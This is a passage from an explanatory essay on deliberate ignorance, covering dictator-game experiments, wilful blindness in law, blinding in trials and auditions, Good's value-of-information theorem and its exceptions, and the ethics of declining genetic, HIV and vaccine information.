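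| Other–other | A fair or an efficient division between two charities | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| No trade-off | Two charities, where one option is better for one charity and no worse for the other | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People can't be selfish in the other–other context because none of the money is theirs, yet they ignored the information almost as often. They may have wanted to avoid choosing between fairness and efficiency. The third context doesn't involve that dilemma, so the most likely explanation for ignorance there is inattention or lack of interest.

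The researchers then compared the same people's behavior across contexts. Of those who stayed ignorant in the self–other context, about 41% did so only there. Roughly half of this group (52%) had been generous when they could see the payoffs and selfish when they could avoid seeing them, as one would expect of people looking for an excuse. Most of the rest were selfish both times. Multiplying the two percentages gives the study's estimate that about 21% of ignorance in the self–other context fits a wish to be selfish without seeming so. A cruder method, which compares only the overall rates in the first two contexts, gives 9%.

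Neither figure is precise. A person who ignores everything may be inattentive in one context and looking for an excuse in another, but the method classifies her only as inattentive. This would make 21% too low, as would the higher dropout rate among less generous participants. On the other hand, 16% of those who ever stayed ignorant did so only in the other–other context, where nobody needed an excuse for selfishness. If some of that was chance, some of the apparent excuse-seeking probably was too. The hidden version of the third context always came in the last wave, when people were ignoring less in general, so 13.5% may understate inattention.

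Other experiments do show that some people want to stay ignorant. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) let participants pay to open an envelope whose contents mattered for a moral choice, or pay to leave it closed. On average, participants paid to leave it closed, but when nothing moral was at stake, most paid for the information. Inattentive people wouldn't pay to stay ignorant, so the motive that Dana, Weber and Kuang proposed is real, though probably less common than the 40% suggests.

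This matters for Hertwig and Engel's whole classification by function. A dictator who overlooks the button gains a dollar and an excuse, but she did not stay ignorant to get them. If she never considered looking, her ignorance isn't deliberate under their definition. To infer a function from behaviour, researchers need to remove the supposed gain and see whether people start looking.

### Avoiding liability

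Courts face the same problem of inference, with higher stakes. Many criminal statutes apply only to people who act knowingly, which gives smugglers a reason to avoid finding out what they are carrying. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of his car. He admitted knowing about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge.

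American judges can now give juries an "ostrich instruction", which allows them to find that a defendant knew a fact if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if he believes a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. This was a civil patent case, but the Court drew on criminal law for the test, and lower courts also use it in criminal cases.

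The legal test is much narrower than Hertwig and Engel's definition, under which someone can be deliberately ignorant just by deciding not to ask. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), an appeals court reversed the conviction of a landlord who had rented a house to gamblers. He had shown no curiosity about what they did there, but he had taken no steps to avoid finding out. The dictator who doesn't press the button would probably not meet the test either, since she has taken no action and a 50% chance of harm is arguably not a high probability.

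The law sometimes encourages deliberate ignorance. American courts can triple the damages for willful patent infringement, and an engineer who has never read a patent is harder to accuse of infringing it willfully. Lemley and Tangri's *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003) describes how lawyers therefore advised companies not to let their engineers read other firms' patents. This advice works against the main purpose of publishing patents, which is to let engineers learn from them.

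### Staying impartial

Ignorance can also keep people from favouring themselves or anyone else. The philosopher John Rawls made this the basis of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which he asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or what they would want from life. Someone who might turn out to be poor has no reason to choose rules that favour the rich. Readers who try the exercise cannot forget these things about themselves, so they must disregard what they know, and they may not fully succeed.

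Double-blind trials avoid that difficulty, because the people who assess the patients never learn who got the drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, examined 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) covered far more trials in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* and found no average difference. But they mostly compared separate trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding, so the 2012 study is cleaner evidence that knowing can bias a judgment.

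The most famous example is the blind orchestra audition. From the 1970s, many American orchestras auditioned players behind a screen, and the share of women in the top orchestras rose from under 5% in 1970 to about 25% in the late 1990s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used audition records to estimate how much the screen had contributed. They reported that it raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and might explain about a quarter of the increase in women's share.

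These numbers are much less certain than their fame suggests. The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen pointed out in *Blind auditions and gender discrimination* (2019) that women did relatively worse behind the screen in the raw data. Goldin and Rouse knew this and thought the screen had attracted weaker female candidates. When they compared the same musicians in blind and open auditions, the women did better behind the screen, but the samples were small. The screen appeared to hurt women in semi-final rounds, and its estimated effect on final hiring was not statistically significant. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Did blind orchestra auditions really benefit women?* (2019), could not find clear support in the paper for its most quoted claims. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged the large standard errors. The study is compatible with a substantial benefit to women, a small one or none.

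Hiding information can hurt the people it is meant to help. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon report an experiment with French firms that had volunteered. Minority candidates were less likely to get an interview when the firms could not see their names. Firms that volunteer may already favour minority candidates, or at least make allowances for gaps in their résumés, which anonymity would have prevented.

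Fath, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *Blinding Curiosity*, found that when people could blind themselves to potentially biasing information about someone they were about to evaluate, many chose to see it, partly out of curiosity. Fath's *Encouraging Self-Blinding in Hiring* (2023) also reports that people with hiring experience were more willing to forgo an applicant's race and sex when a list named them outright than when it offered a name and a photograph, which reveal much the same information.

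### When someone else imposes the ignorance

In many of these cases, the ignorant person did not make the choice, which again raises Kornhauser's question about whose deliberation counts. An orchestra that puts up a screen has chosen ignorance for itself, even if one member of the jury would rather see the players. A patient who joins a double-blind trial has agreed not to know which treatment she gets. Both fit Hertwig and Engel's definition, but the proposers whom Conrads and Irlenbusch kept uninformed do not, because they had no choice. Responders treated these proposers more leniently than those who had chosen not to look.

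A law that stops employers from asking about criminal records lies in between, like the sealed record. Agan and Starr (2018) studied such laws in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* by sending about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City. Before the laws, employers who asked about records called back white applicants 7% more often than similar black applicants. Afterwards the gap at those employers grew to 43%, apparently because they used race to guess at the records they could no longer ask about.

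## When choosing not to know is rational or right

A person can gain from ignorance and still lose more than she gains. The usual benchmark for weighing the two is a proof by the statistician I. J. Good, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), that a rational agent who can look at free information before choosing never expects to lose by looking. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

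### Good's argument

Suppose two states of the world are equally likely. Option A pays 100 in the first state and nothing in the second, while option B pays 60 in both. Someone who has to choose without knowing the state expects 50 from A and 60 from B, so she takes B. If she can find out the state first, she takes A in the first state and B in the second, which gives her 80 on average. The instrumental value of the information is the increase in her expected payoff, which here is 20.

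Good's proof generalises this. Whatever the informed agent learns, she can pick the act that is best in light of it, whereas the uninformed agent has to pick one act for all cases:

Σ<sub>p</sub> Cr(p) × max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | p) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> EU(a)

Here *p* stands for each thing she might learn, Cr(*p*) for how probable she thinks it is, and EU(*a* | *p*) for the expected utility of act *a* once she has learned it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. If it can choose the best tax regime for each American state separately, it will do at least as well as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

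The proof needs several premises:

- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, and she will still judge by the same utilities after looking.
- Her probabilities are single numbers, and she updates them by conditionalization. After learning *p*, her probability for any claim becomes her earlier probability for that claim given *p*.
- Looking is free. Ahmed and Salow stress that this rules out costs in time, money and lost opportunities, and anything else the agent regards as a cost.
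- Looking does not change the events that determine how well her acts turn out. It changes only her beliefs about them.
- Exactly one of the things she might learn is true, and looking tells her which.

Even then, the result concerns only what she expects beforehand. She may follow a tip about a horse race that turns out to be wrong and lose money she would otherwise have kept.

### Which premise each exception breaks

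The assumption that looking has no downside fails if what the agent learns can distress her. Suppose that learning the second state holds would upset her by an amount worth *d*. This would happen half the time, so looking is now worth 80 − *d*/2, which is less than 60 if *d* is more than 40. If learning that the first state holds would also bring her relief worth 10, the distress would have to exceed 50 before she should stay ignorant.

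Now suppose B is the only option left, so she can't act on the news. She gets 60 whether she looks or not, so only her feelings matter, and she should look if she expects more relief than distress. A Huntington's test comes close to this for someone who would not change her plans about work, money or children.

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". In his statement of the proof, the utility of an act depends only on the act and the state of the world, not on how the agent feels about knowing that state. But one can also keep the theorem, which assumes that getting information has no drawbacks, and say that it doesn't cover painful information. This leads to the same advice about when to avoid information.

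The premise that looking does not affect the relevant events fails when other people react. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can make information harmful. Suppose two farmers each have a harvest worth 100 and know that hail will destroy one of them, but not which. They can agree to share what is left, which guarantees each of them 50. If a public forecast identifies the field before they agree, the farmer whose harvest is safe has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer then faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worse than a certain 50 for anyone who dislikes risk. The benefit of Ann's switching off her radio also depends on another person's reaction.

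Carrillo and Mariotti's non-smoker violates the first premise, because she cannot count on her later self to use the information as she would wish.

The fourth exception concerns people who can't put a single number on a probability. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that free information can then have negative value. Grünwald and Halpern explain one way this happens in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014). Suppose a doctor has to predict whether a patient will recover from an illness, and she knows that 90% of patients do. A new blood test is available, but nobody knows how its result relates to recovery. If she allows for every possible relation, the chance of recovery could be anything from 0 to 1 after either a positive or a negative result. Statisticians call this dilation, because the range of probabilities widens whatever she observes.

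If the doctor then protects herself against the worst case, she will in effect toss a coin and be right half the time. If she had ignored the test, she would have predicted recovery and been right 90% of the time.

She could avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to predict recovery whatever the test showed. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that, for a cautious agent of this kind, free information can have negative value only if she can't adopt a policy that ignores it. This gives some support to Hertwig and Engel's decision to cover both not seeking information and not using it. Someone who can reliably disregard a fact has less reason to avoid hearing it, but, as Kornhauser noted, people are bad at disregarding what they know.

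Ahmed and Salow argue against the last premise with the example of a clock that has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can locate the hand only to within one position on either side. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or the same for a bet on even. Before looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither bet. If the hand is at 53, after a glance she knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the number is even, she buys the bet on odd and loses. She can foresee before she looks that a glance will lead her to buy a losing bet.

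This counterexample depends on a disputed view of perception, on which a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow accept that the view is controversial, but reply that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on rejecting that view. The other exceptions matter far more for most of Hertwig and Engel's cases.

### Expected utility or simple rules

Economists usually deal with the first exception by adding feelings to the utility function. *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, Brown and Walasek's chapter in the 2021 book, reviews many such models. In one by Kőszegi, seeing a doctor can get a patient better treatment but may also reveal that she is ill, and she stays away if the expected dread outweighs the benefit. In another, by Golman and Loewenstein, bad news hurts partly because it makes people think about the subject more, so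 someone may avoid a question even if she already suspects the answer.

Hertwig and Engel doubt that expected-utility models are enough to explain deliberate ignorance, partly because preferences are often unstable. In Grossman's experiment, dictators stayed ignorant far more often when they could do so without clicking. It is hard to believe that their feelings about the recipient differed that much.

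People are also poor at predicting how they will feel. Brown and Walasek point out that someone considering a Huntington's test may vividly imagine hearing the result in the doctor's office, but think much less about her life after she has got used to it. They think most models neglect this distinction between getting information and having it. In *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (1992), Wiggins and colleagues followed people who took the test. A year later, those who had received bad news were on average no more distressed than before the test. These people had volunteered and received counselling, so others might cope less well. But if someone in the earlier example expects distress worth 50 and would feel only 20, she will refuse information that would have made her better off.

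Finally, people may not have specified their goals. A former East German deciding whether to read her Stasi file may want the truth, a quiet life and her old friends, but not have decided how much of one she would give up for another. An economist can assign weights to these goals, but the woman herself may not have weighted them until she is forced to choose.

As an alternative, Hertwig and Engel propose that people use simple heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that researchers judge these by their ecological rationality, meaning how well they serve a person's goals in the environment where she uses them. The rule "don't ask if you couldn't bear one of the answers" would have served many people at risk of HIV fairly well in 1986, when doctors could do little for them, provided they took precautions to protect others. After effective combination treatment arrived in 1996, following the same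 rule could kill them, so it could stop being rational without any change in the person or the rule.

Ignoring information can also improve a decision directly. A forecaster with few past cases may overfit her model, fitting it to chance patterns in the data, and may predict better if she leaves some variables out. Good's agent never has this problem because she starts with a probability for everything and updates without error. Brown and Walasek also mention models in which decision-makers deliberately use small samples because this helps them notice real patterns, though it also produces some false alarms.

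It is harder to say which heuristic people use when they decide not to know something. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's regret theory is one candidate, but it doesn't cover bargaining or blind auditions, and Hertwig and Engel concede that no single theory is likely to account for all six functions. Brown and Walasek's review supports this view. Models based on the content of beliefs fit emotion regulation and suspense, and models based on better decisions fit performance. A third group of models, in which people protect their identity or the consistency of their beliefs, matches none of the six functions, though it overlaps with strategic ignorance.

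### Can a model with feelings be wrong?

If economists can add any feeling as a cost, they can explain any choice. When the woman in the example refuses to look, they infer that her distress would exceed 40, and when she looks, that it would not. Brown and Walasek partly accept this objection. They describe many economic models as "as-if" accounts, which identify preferences that would make a person's behaviour consistent but don't assume that the person does the calculation. A model used only in this way redescribes the choice, so it can't be wrong about it.

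Economists can test the model by holding the feeling fixed and changing something else. Suppose a new treatment, option C, pays 90 in the second state and nothing in the first. A person who doesn't look still does best with B, which pays 60. A person who looks now takes A or C, depending on the state, and gets 95 on average, so she should refuse only if her distress would exceed 70. The model predicts that someone with a distress of 50, who used to refuse, will start to look. If many such people still refused, economists could defend the model only by claiming that the treatment had made the bad news more upsetting, which they would need to show separately.

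Payments, like the vouchers in Thornton's HIV study, provide another test. Without the new treatment, someone with a distress of 50 loses only 5 on average by looking, so any payment above 5 should be enough to get her to look.

Models can also make conflicting predictions. According to Brown and Walasek, a model by Epstein implies that people avoid information when a bad outcome is very likely and seek it when they expect a good one. Regret theory in its basic form takes no account of likelihood. An experiment that changed only the probability of bad news could therefore count against one of the two. Andries and Haddad's model implies that investors who hate disappointment will prefer occasional large reports to frequent small ones. These predictions can be tested, but each comes from a specific assumption about feelings, so the general idea that feelings matter would not be refuted even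 if all of them failed.

### When others bear the cost

A choice can be rational for the person who makes it and still be wrong. Economists often judge a policy by whether its total gains exceed its total losses. By that standard, if a man's ignorance gives him peace of mind worth 50 and harms his partner by 40, it is efficient, even if he never compensates her. Hertwig and Engel discuss such "efficient ignorance" and expect most people to reject it. The obvious objection is that she bears a risk she never agreed to, while he gets all the benefit.

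Hertwig and Engel turn to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. This harm principle protects James Watson's choice not to learn his Alzheimer's risk. It offers much less protection to a man who does not collect his HIV test result and has unprotected sex, since he may infect someone his treatment would have kept safe.

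But this does not mean he has a duty to know. If he abstained, or took the same precautions as a man who knew he had the virus, he would expose his partner to much less risk. He owes her protection, and a test is usually the most reliable way to provide it, because people seldom take precautions for years against something they only suspect. The principle also does not settle whether the state should force anyone to take a test. Compulsion might prevent some infections but cause others by keeping people away from clinics.

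International declarations recognise a right not to know. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls for respect for each person's decision whether to learn the results of a genetic test. Defenders usually base this right on autonomy, meaning a person's authority over her own life. Harris and Keywood object in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001) that autonomy counts against the right, because someone who lacks crucial facts about her future can't properly direct her life. A woman who plans a career and a family without knowing that she will develop Huntington's disease in her forties may make plans she would reject if she knew.

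Andorno replies in *The Right Not to Know* (2004) that choosing to remain ignorant can itself be autonomous. This is persuasive if the patient understands what she is turning down and can change her mind later. The objection still applies to anyone who chooses for her, such as a doctor who withholds a diagnosis because he assumes she could not cope.

The right not to know is harder to protect within families. Suppose a man's maternal grandmother had Huntington's disease and his mother does not want to know whether she inherited the gene. If he takes the test and it is positive, the gene almost certainly came through her. He can try to keep the result secret, but she may eventually find out, and his right to know will then have overridden her right not to know.

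An older tradition treats knowledge as a duty. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant urged people to dare to know and blamed laziness and cowardice for their dependence on others. But he wanted people to think for themselves, which they can do while leaving some facts unlearned, as Watson did when he declined one result. The duty to know is more convincing when other people's lives are at stake. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held him guilty even if the ship arrived safely.

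*Normative Implications of Deliberate Ignorance* (Krueger et al., 2021), another chapter of Hertwig and Engel's book, sorts such cases in a two-by-two table by who chooses ignorance and who is affected. An individual may choose mainly for herself, as Wexler did, or leave others with the consequences, as in the HIV case. A group may choose for itself, like an orchestra that auditions players behind a screen, or for outsiders, like a legislature that stops employers from asking about criminal records. The table makes it easier to see who needs to consent, but few choices fit neatly into one cell. Even Watson's result was partly about his sons, since each inherited one of his two copies of the gene.

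### Unread evidence about vaccines

When one person decides whether to be vaccinated, many others may bear some of the risk. *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur, 2024) reports an online experiment that asked 1,200 Americans whether they would accept each of eight COVID-19 vaccines. Participants could always see the brand, technology and country of origin, but they could see the side effects, the benefits and the probabilities of each only by moving the mouse over the boxes that hid them.

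People who described themselves as against COVID-19 vaccination opened no boxes in 18% of their decisions, compared with 9% for neutral participants and 7% for those in favour. When opponents opened nothing, they almost always refused the vaccine. Partial ignorance also mattered. Participants who read that a vaccine could cause blood clots but didn't check how rare they were were much more likely to refuse it than those who read both pieces of information. Those who saw a mild side effect, such as tiredness, without checking how common it was were more likely to accept.

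The article's evidence does not fully support its title. Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations and did not show that ignorance caused refusal. Someone who has already decided to refuse a vaccine has little reason to open the boxes. The researchers also did not ask participants why they left boxes closed. They doubt that prior knowledge was the main reason, because participants ignored information about vaccines approved in the United States about as often as information about unfamiliar ones (46% and 41%). Distrust is another possible reason, since a person who thinks the figures are false gains little by reading them.

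A duty to read the evidence might not change many decisions either. The researchers' computer model of the choices suggests that opponents tended to disregard the probabilities even after looking at them. Some supporters accepted vaccines without reading anything, probably because they trusted scientists or health authorities. They were as ignorant of the evidence as the opponents who read nothing, but Mill's principle doesn't justify interfering with them. It applies to the risk of infecting others, which COVID-19 vaccines reduced only partly and for a limited time.

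### Judging each class on its merits

Hertwig and Engel conclude that deliberate ignorance is neither good nor bad in itself, and that each class has to be judged on its merits. This conclusion rules out both a general duty to know and a general right to remain ignorant whatever the consequences. It helps less with particular cases, because the classes are too broad. Strategic ignorance, for example, covers both a non-smoker who protects herself from temptation and a smuggler who avoids asking what is in his car. Similarly, blinding usually makes a drug trial more reliable, but anonymous résumés hurt minority candidates in the French experiment.

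Whether deliberate ignorance is defensible depends less on its class than on whether anyone could act on the information, who would suffer if nobody did, whether those people agreed to the risk, and whether the chooser could protect them without knowing. A woman who declines a Huntington's test and a man who never collects his HIV result may both be protecting their peace of mind. Huntington's has no cure and she cannot infect anyone, though she may need to think harder about the test if she plans to have children. If he has HIV, treatment would keep him alive and protect his partner, so his choice is much harder to defend.
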